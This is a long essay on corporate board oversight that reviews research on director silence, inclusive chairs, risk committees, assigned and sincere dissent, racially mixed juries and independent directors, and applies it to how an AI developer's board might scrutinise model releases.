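Suppose that five of an AI developer's seven directors privately think outside testers had too little time with a new model. Each sees that the other six look calm, assumes she has misunderstood something technical, and says nothing. The board approves the release unanimously. This could happen even if all seven directors were independent and well informed, and an eighth with the same doubt might stay quiet too. Asking each director for a view before the discussion began would help more.

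One member's objection can lead others to speak up, but it may also cause damaging conflict. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a group in which one member finally objected to unlawful conduct. Several others quickly agreed with her, but the resulting turmoil between her and the other members started the group's collapse.

Silence and praise can also mislead the chief executive. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) surveyed a large sample of US chief executives, other senior managers and directors between 2001 and 2007. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement were less likely to change strategy when their companies performed badly, and the poor performance tended to persist. They may also have been more likely to lose their jobs eventually. These are correlations, and stubborn chief executives may simply attract more flattery. But the findings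 suggest that an executive who presents a risky release as safe may sincerely believe it, because no one has told them otherwise.

### How the chair affects disagreement

Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues, in *Too Unsafe to Monitor?*, studied what happens after a director disagrees with the chief executive. They began with five Australian financial institutions (three credit unions, a pension fund and a health insurer) that had asked them for board reviews in 2013 and 2014. Almost all the directors were outsiders, and no chief executive also chaired the board. The researchers filmed seven meetings, more than 17 hours in all, and interviewed 39 outside directors and five executives.

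The films contained 16 disagreements with a chief executive that lasted at least a minute, and their average length was more than eight minutes. The researchers rated how intense each disagreement was, how much the chair encouraged others to contribute, and how much the other directors then sought information from the chief executive.

Sharp disagreements usually prompted fewer questions than mild ones. The other directors sought little information from the chief executive in five of the seven most intense disagreements, but in only one of the nine milder ones.

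At the institution the researchers call Echo, the chair disputed the chief executive's explanation for disappointing financial results. Directors argued among themselves and talked over one another, two of them withdrew from the discussion, and after nearly half an hour the board had decided nothing. At Bravo, the disagreement was about a consultant the chief executive wanted to hire for an important strategic decision. The chair repeatedly summarised what people were saying, asked for other views, and gave no opinion until about halfway through. Every director took part, and after 24 minutes the board and the chief executive agreed on what to do.

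Veltrop and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological safety, a group's shared confidence that its members will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. One of Echo's directors called the chair a "bulldozer", and another cited as progress that "at least we've stopped swearing in meetings". At a third institution, Delta, the chair was so quiet that directors did not know what he or she was thinking, and one director said that nobody really wanted to raise things. By contrast, a director at Bravo said that when there was tension, the chair went round the table and asked everyone to contribute. Asking each director in this way would also bring out the doubts that the directors Westphal and Bednar studied kept to themselves.

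However, the two studies describe different psychological problems. The directors in Westphal and Bednar's study censored themselves because they misjudged what their colleagues thought. The directors at Echo knew that others disagreed with the chief executive, but they attacked one another's criticisms instead of finding out whether the chief executive was right.

The films alone are weak evidence that the chair's behaviour affects how much information directors seek. Leaving out the mildest disagreements, directors sought little information in four of the six cases where the chair did little to involve others, and in one of the six where the chair did more. But all six cases where the chair did little were at Delta and Echo, which also had five of the seven most intense disagreements. The other two, both at Bravo, were the only intense ones where the chair did more, and in one of them the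 directors fell silent anyway. Delta and Echo may have had harder problems or more quarrelsome directors.

The researchers therefore surveyed 310 outside directors on 64 Dutch boards. Directors used seven-point scales to rate how often they disagreed with the chief executive, how much the chair listened and gave everyone a chance to speak, and how safe it was to raise difficult issues. Each chief executive separately rated how closely each director monitored top managers, because a director who is happy with the board might otherwise give it high marks for everything.

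Under a chair of average inclusiveness, more disagreement went with somewhat less monitoring, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was clearer evidence that the relationship varied with how inclusive the chair was. The estimates imply that when a chair was one standard deviation less inclusive than average, an extra point of disagreement went with about 0.9 points less monitoring. When the chair was one standard deviation more inclusive, disagreement was barely related to monitoring. Boards typically differed from the average level of disagreement by only about 0.4 points, which would correspond to about 0.3 points less monitoring under the less inclusive chair.

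Psychological safety seemed to explain much of this pattern. Under less inclusive chairs, directors felt less safe on boards with more disagreement, and directors on less safe boards monitored less. The evidence for this whole chain is fairly thin, however, because the 95% confidence interval (0.01 to 0.86) only just excludes zero.

These boards were also mostly contented, with directors giving average scores of 6.2 out of 7 for safety and 2.6 for disagreement. All the boards had volunteered, and those with frightened directors would probably not have signed up for a survey about how they treat them. Veltrop and colleagues add that cause and effect may run the other way, since directors who monitor a company closely may understand it better and have less to disagree about. Chief executives and directors may also have experienced their disagreements differently. A chief executive might not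 think that a director who keeps arguing is monitoring well.

Boards whose directors reported getting good information on time had lower monitoring scores, even after allowing for other differences. One of the three questions behind the score is how much a director seeks information from managers, and directors who already have what they need may have less reason to ask. If an AI developer sent every dangerous test result straight to its board, its directors might therefore appear to be doing less by this measure.

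Independence hardly varied in either half of the research, so the results cannot show whether independent directors monitor better than others. They do suggest that boards made up almost entirely of outsiders can differ a great deal in how well they question a chief executive. About a third of the Dutch directors were women, and chief executives rated their monitoring about the same as men's. Veltrop and colleagues suggest that more diverse boards will disagree more and so depend more on a good chair, but they did not study changes in board membership. They also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that one outside director on a safe board could restrain managers better than an unsafe board made up entirely of skilled independent directors.

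The researchers also did not study boards chaired by the chief executive, which remain common in the United States. It must be harder for chief executives to draw out objections to their own plans. The study did not check whether better discussions led to better decisions, either. Bravo's board reached agreement after 24 minutes, for example, but we do not know whether the consultant was good.

### Risk committees and the whole board

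A risk committee can meet more often than the full board and learn more about a technical subject, but it may also let the other directors stop paying attention. In Board Agenda, Thomas Keusch describes his research with Christopher Ittner, which used survey data from 297 listed companies in 28 countries. A dedicated risk committee alone had no significant association with how involved the board actually was in overseeing risk. The association was strongest when a company gave the duty to both the whole board and one of its committees. Boards were least involved, and understood risk oversight least, at companies that had not formally given the duty to anyone.

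Companies with more involved boards also had more developed ways of identifying, measuring and communicating risk. Companies where these practices were more developed had lower risk later on and better operating performance. Well-run companies may do all of these things, so the survey cannot show that involving the board caused the improvement. Keusch and Ittner's measures of risk included share price volatility, which captures danger to investors better than danger to the public and cannot be measured for unlisted developers, which have no daily share price.

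Directors sometimes treat risk as an opportunity as well as a threat. For *Reconciling risk as threat and opportunity*, Bryce, Ashby and Ring (2024) interviewed 30 people, mostly current or former directors, at 29 British organisations. Some boards relied on documented procedures and concentrated on threats, while others were more flexible and concentrated on opportunities. A board could switch between these approaches from one decision to the next. One AI developer's board might therefore examine a release as a security problem, while another might consider how it would affect market share. The researchers approached 50 organisations, chosen partly because they had professional connections that might help them gain access. Those that declined mostly cited a lack of time, so the study may have missed directors who would also be too busy to read a long safety report.

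Keusch points out that boards do not usually invite risk officers to their meetings and chief executives may be selective about what they pass on. He suggests letting risk officers talk to the board without the chief executive in the room. In the earlier example of a release two weeks away, the directors could then have heard the chief risk officer's objection, which the managers' paper left out.

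## Experiments on dissent and mixed groups

Researchers who film a board or read its minutes cannot tell whether dissent made a decision better, because boards that argue may differ from quiet boards in other ways. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random and giving every group the same task. However, these groups are not much like real boards, and the tasks often have no right answer.

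### Assigned critics

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began assigning someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Management researchers borrowed the idea to test company strategy. In a typical experiment, such as *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people read about a company and recommend a strategy for it. Some get only the analysis and proposals of expert staff. Others also get criticism from a devil's advocate, or take part in "dialectical inquiry", in which the critic also offers a rival plan.

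Early experiments produced conflicting results. Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of the research on devil's advocacy in 1990. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both methods improve a group's performance compared with relying on experts alone.

Many real boards may not clear even that low bar. The Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied almost always had only one option to consider, like the people who got only the experts' plan. Almost any organised criticism might help a board in that position. The comparison doesn't show whether a devil's advocate would help a board that already asks good questions.

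There is also some evidence on which method to use. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan. An AI developer's board might accept a slower process for better assumptions three months before a launch, but not two weeks before.

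### Sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that people respond to an assigned critic the same way they respond to someone who really disagrees. She describes two experiments on this in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to more than $525,000. Everyone started below $150,000, as earlier tests had predicted. The messages each participant received from the other three had been written in advance. In these messages, two of the others agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too or argued for a high award. Participants believed that the high award was either the person's real opinion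 or a position the experimenter had asked for. The arguments were identical in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an apparently sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more arguments for the view they already held. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change position.

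*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether a better devil's advocate would work. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants afterwards suggested as many solutions as they could. An accomplice of the experimenters typed the same dissenting comments in every group. Some participants thought she was sincere. Others knew she had been asked to play devil's advocate. Of these, some knew that she privately disagreed with her assigned position, some knew that she agreed with it, and some did not know what she thought.

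Only the apparently sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. A devil's advocate did no better when everyone knew she believed her own arguments than when she was pretending. Asking her to object seems to have been enough to remove the benefit.

This doesn't contradict the strategy experiments, which mostly compare an assigned critic with no critic. An assigned critic could be better than none and still worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. It is hard to know how much worse, because Nemeth reports which condition did best but not by how much. She and her colleagues also measured thoughts and solutions rather than decisions, and a board could think of many ways to make a model safer but still choose a bad one.

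The "sincere" dissenter was also following a script, so the experiments isolate how listeners react when they believe a dissenter means what she says. They leave out what a real dissenter might do differently, such as calling the outside testers, raising the subject again at the next meeting or voting against the release. The advantage of sincere dissent might therefore be larger in practice than in the laboratory.

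*Better Than Individuals?*, a 2019 review by O'Connor and Nemeth, again concludes that role-played dissent works less well, but it is not an independent check on Nemeth's own experiments.

Serious preparation may close some of the gap between assigned and authentic dissent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm that requires a memo against each stock it has decided to buy. The writer spends several days on the memo and then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent", although she offers it as an example, not an experimental result. An AI developer could ask for a similar memo against each major release, ideally from someone with access to the test logs.

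### Should directors take turns as the contrarian?

In *Why Boards Should Have Rotating Contrarians*, law professors Brakman Reiser and Hill (2026) propose building dissent into the board's routine. Their examples of passive boards include that of Boeing, whose safety failures they link to nearly 350 deaths. Under the proposal, as they summarized it on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in March 2026, one director at a time would argue against every proposal due for a vote and suggest alternatives. The contrarian would also question managers' reports and step in when the board seemed to agree too easily. After a fixed term, another director would take over.

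Rotation is meant to stop colleagues from dismissing one person as always negative and give every director practice at disagreeing. Siobhan Sweeney, an MBA student whose research the University of Cambridge has publicised, instead proposed that public companies appoint a single "Contrarian Director". A permanent contrarian would have more time to learn which test results to doubt, but colleagues might find it easier to ignore someone who objects to everything.

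Brakman Reiser and Hill accept that "a real, rather than a pretend, dissenter" would be more powerful. In January 2024, Brakman Reiser described an earlier version of the idea, for nonprofit boards, in The Conversation. She called it "primarily just a theory at this point" and said its most serious challenge was inauthentic dissent. She had heard that a large grant-making organisation gave this job to a member of its investment committee, but could not confirm it.

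Nemeth's findings suggest that the role could even weaken a sincere objection. Suppose a director thinks the outside testers had too little time with a new model, and it is her turn as contrarian. Her colleagues may assume she is just doing her job, and she might have had more influence if she had raised the same doubt before she held the role. Telling them she means it may not help, since participants in the 2001 experiment knew when the devil's advocate believed her own arguments. A vote against the release would be harder to dismiss, but the experiment didn't test this. A board could also let a contrarian with real doubts hand the role to someone else for that decision.

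On the other hand, Nemeth's first experiment may understate what a contrarian can do on a real board. Every participant began by favouring a low award, so nobody silently agreed with the devil's advocate. In the earlier example, where five of seven directors privately had doubts, a routine objection from one of them might be enough to make the other four speak, without changing anyone's mind. Brakman Reiser and Hill also expect directors to become more willing to dissent after their turn as contrarian, which a single laboratory session cannot test.

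They do not expect the contrarian to supply technical expertise. Brakman Reiser adds that new contrarians would be no match for established leaders who are willing to deceive the board. An AI developer would therefore still need someone who understands the tests, and its directors would need a way to see the results.

### Racially mixed juries

Supporters of diverse boards often hope that people with different backgrounds will disagree sincerely, without anyone being assigned to dissent. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, tested whether a group's racial mix affects how well it handles evidence.

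Sommers recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them on jury duty at a county courthouse, and formed 29 mock juries of six. Fifteen juries had four White members and two Black members, and the other 14 were all White. He put two Black jurors on each mixed jury because a person alone in a minority is more likely to stay quiet or give in. Each jury watched a 30-minute video summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, and then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

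| Measure | Mixed juries | All-White juries |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured a guilty verdict before discussion | 31% | 51% |
| Average length of discussion | 51 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Case facts raised, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The mixed juries made about one error every 12 minutes, compared with one every five minutes for the all-White juries. The difference in facts raised is about 0.8 standard deviations, and the difference in errors is about 1.2. These are large effects, but 29 juries is a small sample, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in facts raised runs from about 0.1 to 1.6 standard deviations. The people who counted the facts and errors could see which juries were mixed, although they did not know what Sommers expected to find.

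White jurors raised most of the additional facts. They raised an average of 5.3 new facts each in mixed juries and 4.3 in all-White ones, while Black jurors raised 4.7. White jurors also made fewer errors in mixed juries. Both types of jury left about a third of their errors uncorrected, so the mixed juries seem to have done better mainly by making fewer errors rather than correcting a larger share of them.

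Some of the change came before anyone had spoken. Among White participants who had seen that they would be in a mixed group, 34% privately favoured a guilty verdict, against 51% of those in all-White groups. Sommers suggests that White jurors in mixed groups worried more about appearing prejudiced and so studied the evidence more carefully, though he did not measure this directly. If he is right, a mixed board might not make directors more careful when they decide whether a model is too good at hacking, because they have much less reason to worry about appearing prejudiced.

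Sommers also asked half of the juries questions about racism before the trial. The questions made jurors less likely to favour a guilty verdict but had no reliable effect on the discussions, which suggests that the benefits of a mixed jury do not depend on someone raising the subject of race. The defendant was Black in every session, so the experiment cannot show what would happen in a case with no racial element.

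The study also provides little evidence about whether mixed juries reach better verdicts. Sixteen juries acquitted the defendant, 12 could not agree, and only one, an all-White jury, convicted him. The verdicts varied too little for Sommers to compare them statistically. Later researchers, including Bergold and Kovera in 2022, have also studied the subject. SPSP, a society for social psychologists, has published a summary of jury research with a recommendation that juries be as diverse as possible.

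### Conformity and comfort in mixed groups

Other experiments have tested whether people in mixed groups are more willing to disagree. In *Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity*, Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues put White participants in groups of four whose other three members worked for the experimenters and kept recommending clearly inferior applicants for a college place. Participants went along with them less often when the group was racially mixed, and the researchers found the same in an online version without face-to-face contact.

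Resisting the group was the right choice here because the group was wrong. If people in mixed groups resist only because they trust each other less, they might also resist colleagues who are right. A director who ignored a well-founded warning from a security expert would count as independent-minded on this measure.

Visible differences may also affect people who disagree with others like themselves. Katherine Phillips and a co-author ran two studies of three-person groups for *When surface and deep level diversity collide* (2006), focusing on dissenters who belonged to the visible majority. They found that people saw groups with one visibly different member more positively than groups in which everyone was alike. As in Sommers's juries, the presence of someone different also affected the majority.

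*Effects of Racial Diversity on Complex Thinking in College Students* describes a 2004 experiment with 357 students at three universities, in which researchers varied the race and opinions of people in small discussion groups. They found generally positive effects on "integrative complexity", roughly the ability to see several sides of an issue and connect them. Sommers reports that the White students discussed child labour or capital punishment, and wrote more complex essays afterwards if their group had included a Black member.

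Sommers also reviews research showing that diversity of various kinds can reduce communication and morale, and lead people to leave. In a 1996 study, White participants enjoyed a brainstorming task more in all-White groups, even though mixed groups had more creative and feasible ideas. Diversity is most likely to harm performance on simple tasks, or when members' abilities are also more uneven. Sommers's jurors were equally qualified to judge the case, whereas an AI developer's directors may differ widely in how well they understand a test report.

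### How far the results apply to boards

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied "fast-advancing middle managers" over time as they worked on strategic planning. Of all the participants in these experiments, these managers were the most like directors, but they were not overseeing a chief executive who knew far more than they did.

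Participants in the experiments also risked little by dissenting. Sommers paid his participants $10 an hour, and they had no careers at stake in the jury room, whereas a director who dissents may lose a well-paid seat. Brakman Reiser and Hill point out that managers still choose most directors, and that a director known for agreeing is more likely to be chosen and kept. Nemeth could supply a dissenter when she needed one, so her experiments show how a group responds to dissent but not how to get a director to voice it.

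Perhaps the biggest difference between these juries and a board is who controls the evidence. Every juror saw the same video, and nobody had a reason to leave anything out of it. Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts that a chief executive will tell a tougher board less, and an experiment that fixes the evidence in advance cannot detect that effect. A mixed board that matched Sommers's best juries might discuss every fact in the managers' paper accurately and still miss whatever the paper left out.

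## Statistical studies of independent directors

Economists have compared thousands of companies to find out whether those with more independent directors do better. Most of these studies measure profits and share prices, which listed companies publish. Some measure something closer to scrutiny. For example, *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2015) examines how readily boards dismiss a chief executive after bad results.

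### Independence and profits

Early research found little evidence that independent boards raise profits. *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance* (Dalton, Daily and colleagues, 1998) pooled 54 studies of board composition and found little sign of a consistent link with financial results. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998; published in a law journal in 2002) studied large American companies over a longer period. It found that unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but found no evidence that this helped. If anything, companies with a very large majority of independent directors did worse than others.

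More data has not changed the findings much. Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance*, pooled 139 studies covering 45,889 companies. Some correlations between board characteristics and financial performance were statistically significant, but all were too small to matter much. In a single sample of that size, a correlation of 0.01 would pass the usual test of significance, although it would account for only one ten-thousandth of the variation in performance.

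A more favourable meta-analysis, *Corporate boards and firm performance*, reports a significant positive link between independence and performance, which varies with industry and type of company. But it includes only studies that reported simple correlations, which don't account for other differences between companies.

All of these results concern profit. If an independent board prevented a cyberattack by delaying a launch, the company's accounts would show the lost revenue but no offsetting gain, so the delay would look like a mistake in a study of profits. The correlation between board independence and profit might therefore be close to zero whether independent directors make a company much safer or do nothing for safety.

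### Why companies with independent boards differ from others

Even as a guide to profit, these correlations are hard to interpret, because companies choose their own directors. In an influential 1998 model of that choice by Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, the board learns about a chief executive's ability from the company's results and can also investigate further. A chief executive with excellent results is hard to replace, so he can bargain for a board that will watch him less closely. After poor results his position is weaker, and the board becomes more independent.

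Helpful independent directors can look harmful if troubled companies are more likely to appoint them. Suppose 50 healthy companies without independent boards earn a 12% return and 50 troubled ones earn 4%. The troubled companies all appoint independent boards, which raise their returns to 6%. A researcher who then compares the two groups will find that companies with independent boards earn half as much as the others, even though those boards improved returns.

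The bias can also make independent directors look more effective than they are. Guo and Masulis suggest that independent directors who care about their reputations may prefer to join companies that already monitor managers closely. A researcher would then find closer monitoring at companies with more independent directors, even if the directors had not caused it. Similarly, cautious people may be more willing to join the board of an AI developer that is already cautious.

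Graham, Kim and Leary, in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, tested the bargaining theory with records from 1920 to 2011. As the theory predicts, boards became more independent when a new chief executive took over and less independent the longer the chief executive stayed, especially if the company did well. Chief executives also became more likely to chair the board the longer they held the job. However, the effect of a chief executive's time in office was small, and the best predictor of a board's independence was its previous independence.

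If the theory applies to AI developers, a chief executive whose company is growing very fast will be well placed to resist independent directors. Such growth may also come when the company's models are improving fastest and outside scrutiny would be most useful.

### Companies that had to add independent directors

Researchers can avoid the selection problem if something outside a company's control changes its board. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 did this by requiring listed companies to have fully independent audit committees. NYSE and Nasdaq rules on independent board majorities and independent pay and nomination committees followed in 2004 and 2005. Many companies already complied, so researchers could compare them with companies that had to change.

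The usual method is difference-in-differences. If returns rise from 10% to 12% at the companies that had to change, and from 10% to 11% at those that did not, the researcher attributes one percentage point of the rise to the new rules. The second group's returns indicate what would probably have happened without the rules.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used these rules to study how independent directors, whom they call outside directors, affect company performance. They found that adding independent directors helped companies if outsiders could easily get information about them, and harmed them otherwise. In a July 2007 draft, the sample was 2,897 companies, 36% of which did not meet the new audit committee requirement in 2000. By 2005, these companies had raised the share of independent directors on their boards by about 11 percentage points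 more than the others.

They classed a company as hard to understand if few stock analysts forecast its earnings, the forecasts were often wrong, or the analysts disagreed with one another. They then estimated the effect of raising the independent share of the board by ten percentage points.

| Measure, 2000 to 2005 | Companies easy to understand | Companies hard to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | Up 2.9 percentage points | Down 3.9 percentage points |
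| Market value relative to assets (Tobin's Q) | Up 19% | Down 31% |
| Total share return | Up 88 percentage points | Down 69 percentage points |

Across all companies, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This could explain why earlier researchers found so little when they looked at averages.

The direction of these results fits the theory that directors need information to be useful, but their size is hard to believe. On a typical board of ten, a ten-point increase means one more independent director. It would be remarkable if one part-time director could raise a company's share return by 88 percentage points in five years. When Duchin and colleagues compared changes in boards with changes in performance, without using the new law, the estimated effect on return on assets at easily understood companies was about one-sixth as large. They think this simpler method understates the effect.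 But their preferred method assumes that breaking the audit committee rule in 2000 was connected with later performance only through the board. If the companies that broke the rule also had weaker accounting, for instance, other parts of the new law may have affected them more.

An AI developer probably belongs in the second column. Its directors would have to judge dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before, which is much harder than forecasting quarterly earnings. The results give some reason to worry about adding independent directors who have no good way to learn about the models. However, the results concern profit. A company can also change how much its directors know. If outside testers report to the board, directors may find an AI developer easier to understand, even if stock analysts still struggle to understand it.

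Companies seem to take these drawbacks into account, but only slightly. The share of independent directors was about three percentage points lower at the companies that were hardest to understand than at the easiest.

*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes clean evidence on the average effect of requiring independent boards as "limited and contested". It points out that some companies could comply without replacing anyone, because the new definition of independence allowed directors previously classed as non-independent to count as independent. These companies serve as a placebo group because they faced the new rules but kept the same directors. If their performance changed as much as that of companies with new directors, the new directors could not be the cause.

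### Dismissing the chief executive

Performance can change for many reasons, but boards decide directly whether to dismiss a chief executive. Guo and Masulis used the exchanges' rules to study this decision. They matched companies that broke a rule with companies in the same industry that had been about equally likely to break it, and compared how the two groups behaved before and after the rules took effect. The companies that broke the rules had average market values above $6 billion, so they were not especially small.

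The researchers measured how much more likely a board was to force out a chief executive when the company performed badly. In a hypothetical case, boards dismiss 2% of chief executives a year after good results and 4% after bad ones, a difference of two percentage points. If the second figure rises to 6% after a reform and the first stays the same, the difference doubles to four points. These boards have become stricter about poor performance without becoming more willing to dismiss chief executives in general.

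Guo and Masulis found that dismissals of chief executives became more sensitive to performance at companies that had to make their boards more independent. The same happened at companies that already had an independent board but had to make their nominating committee fully independent. In this second group, the effect was stronger if the chief executive had previously sat on the committee. Changes to audit and pay committees had no significant effect. The main results held whether the researchers measured performance by share returns or operating profit.

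The result for nominating committees is particularly useful because it concerns who chooses the directors. Removing the chief executive from that decision seems to have made directors who were already independent more demanding. This suggests that, for an AI developer, how directors are chosen may matter as much as how many are formally independent.

Dismissals provide some of the best evidence that independence increases scrutiny, but they are a narrow measure. They show how a board reacts after something has gone wrong, and a board could react firmly to bad results without having asked any useful questions beforehand. Veltrop and colleagues note that reviews of the wider research give at best mixed support for the idea that independent directors monitor better.

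The study also captures reactions to bad *financial* results. A chief executive who expects to lose her job after a poor year has less reason to delay a profitable launch. If independent directors judge her mainly on revenue, their scrutiny could make an AI developer less safe. Judging her on security failures and on honesty with the board would have the opposite effect, but the study does not show whether independent directors use these criteria.

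Chief executives may also find other ways to keep control. Kim and Lu, in *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power*, used the same rules to study who held the other top jobs. Chief executives whose boards had to become more independent filled more of these jobs with people they had hired, promoted or previously worked with. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including fraud and the arrival of new chief executives.

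This could undo some of the benefit of an independent board, since directors learn about the company mainly from its senior managers. In the earlier example of a release two weeks away, a chief risk officer loyal to the chief executive might not have objected. Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts that a chief executive will tell an independent board less, and Kim and Lu's finding suggests that his colleagues may also become less likely to tell the board what he leaves out.

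### What investors think an independent director is worth

A director's sudden death changes a board for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. In *The value of independent directors*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) studied how share prices changed after such deaths in the United States between 1994 and 2007. According to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2011), their data covered 229 directors, 108 of them independent. Share prices fell by an average of 0.85% after an independent director died, or about $35 million at the average company, which was worth $4 billion.

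Share prices also move for other reasons. If unrelated news typically moved each company's share price by 3% in the days around a death, the average over 108 deaths would be off by about 0.3 percentage points through chance alone. The true fall could then plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 1.4%. The result is therefore unlikely to be entirely luck, but the value of a director remains very uncertain.

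The fall might also reflect the loss of an able person, whatever her ties to the company. But an earlier draft by Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008), which covered 270 deaths, found no significant reaction when the director who died was a manager or had some other tie to the company. The researchers also compared the reactions at different companies to the same person's death. *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that they did this for 30 people who were independent on one board but not on another, and estimated that independence itself was worth about 5% of a company's value.

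That estimate is much larger and less certain. It relies on only 30 people, many of whom may have been executives at the companies where they were not independent. Graham and colleagues found that share prices tend to rise when powerful chief executives die in office, perhaps because shareholders had wanted to replace them. Some of the 5% may therefore reflect investors' relief at losing an executive at one company, rather than the decline in value from losing an independent director at the other.

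These findings do not show what the directors did. Investors may have valued their scrutiny, advice or contacts, and share prices would have reflected only the effect on shareholders. If a director had a reputation for delaying profitable but dangerous products, the share price might have risen after her death.

### Ties that the formal tests miss

The friendships that formal tests of independence miss may be common. Derek Higgs's 2003 review of British boards found that almost half of the non-executives surveyed got their jobs through personal contacts or friendships. Guo and Masulis note that chief executives who influence nominations can favour people who are socially connected to them but meet the official definition of independence.

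In 2009, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim looked for shared backgrounds, such as attending the same university, between chief executives of large American companies and their formally independent directors. Boards that were socially as well as formally independent paid chief executives less and were more likely to dismiss them after poor performance. In 2012, Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate used directors' deaths and retirements to reduce the selection problem. They found that ties between directors and the chief executive lowered a company's value, and that companies with more of these ties made more bad acquisitions.

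The studies of sudden deaths suggest the same thing. In an earlier version of their research, Nguyen and Nielsen (2009) reported that share prices fell less after the death of an independent director who had joined under the current chief executive or had served for a long time. Investors seem to have doubted that these directors were as independent as the rules implied. The UK code's warning about long service reflects a similar doubt.

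Connections to people other than the chief executive may make a director more effective. *Powerful Independent Directors* measures how central each director is in the network of business contacts. Share prices fell significantly after the sudden deaths of well-connected independent directors, but not after those of other independent directors. One interpretation is that well-connected directors can get information from several sources and that managers take their objections more seriously. This would give them more of the influence that bank regulators made a condition of effective challenge. But the best-connected people in a small industry are also more likely to know the chief executive. An AI developer looking for a director who understands frontier models may struggle to find one who has no friends among its managers.

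### Fraud and risk

Fraud is a closer comparison to safety problems than profit is, because managers usually have to hide it from the board. *Powerful Independent Directors* found that companies with better-connected independent directors manipulated their reported earnings less, held their chief executives more accountable, and made fewer acquisitions that destroyed value. These findings concern scrutiny, but they are mostly correlations, and well-connected directors with many offers may well avoid companies whose accounts look suspicious.

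Independent directors may also quit when companies most need them. In *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, Stulz describes his research on this question with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Angie Low. A director who expects bad news has reasons to leave before it breaks, to protect her reputation and avoid the extra work. The researchers found that after directors left unexpectedly, companies performed worse and were more likely to restate their earnings or face a securities fraud lawsuit. The departures may not have caused these problems, since directors may have left because they saw them coming.

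This complicates Fama and Jensen's argument that reputation gives directors a reason to monitor well. Reputation may encourage a director to ask hard questions in a normal year but to resign in a bad one. At an AI developer, a resignation could alert regulators and the public to a problem, but it could also remove the only director willing to object to the next release.

Risk is harder to interpret, because the word means different things to investors and to the public. Hasija and colleagues found that boards that put monitoring ahead of providing resources such as advice and contacts may discourage "strategic risk taking", and that this may hurt financial performance. Investors would object to that. Other people might welcome it if the board had held back a dangerous model, but not if it had cut a speculative model-security project. Both decisions would look the same in a measure of how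 boldly a company invests.

### How long a direct test would take

There are very few frontier AI developers, which makes it hard to study directly whether independent boards improve safety. Such a study would count how many developers have a serious incident each year and compare those that have independent boards with those that don't.

Suppose that 20% of developers without independent boards have a serious incident in a given year, and that independent boards would cut this to 10%. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the test's power), and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of company-years needed in each group is approximately

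*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. With six developers in each group, collecting about 200 company-years per group would take about 33 years. Studying rarer incidents would take longer.

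| Share of developers with an incident each year | Company-years needed in each group | Years needed with six developers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 20% to 10% | About 200 | 33 |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | About 430 | 72 |
| Falls from 2% to 1% | About 2,300 | 385 |

A five-year study would have 30 company-years in each group. If independent boards halved the risk of a serious incident, companies with independent boards would have three incidents on average and the others six, and the study would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Even if independent boards prevented every serious incident, the chance of detecting the effect would still be below 80%.

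These figures are optimistic because they treat each year at each company as separate evidence. Some developers will be more careful than others for reasons unrelated to their boards, and will stay that way from year to year. If the correlation between one year and another at the same company is 0.05, six developers can never provide as much evidence as 120 unrelated company-years, however long the researcher watches them, so a study of this kind could not reach 200. The researcher would need more companies, or companies that changed their boards partway through. Using board changes brings back the selection problem unless something outside the companies' control caused the changes.

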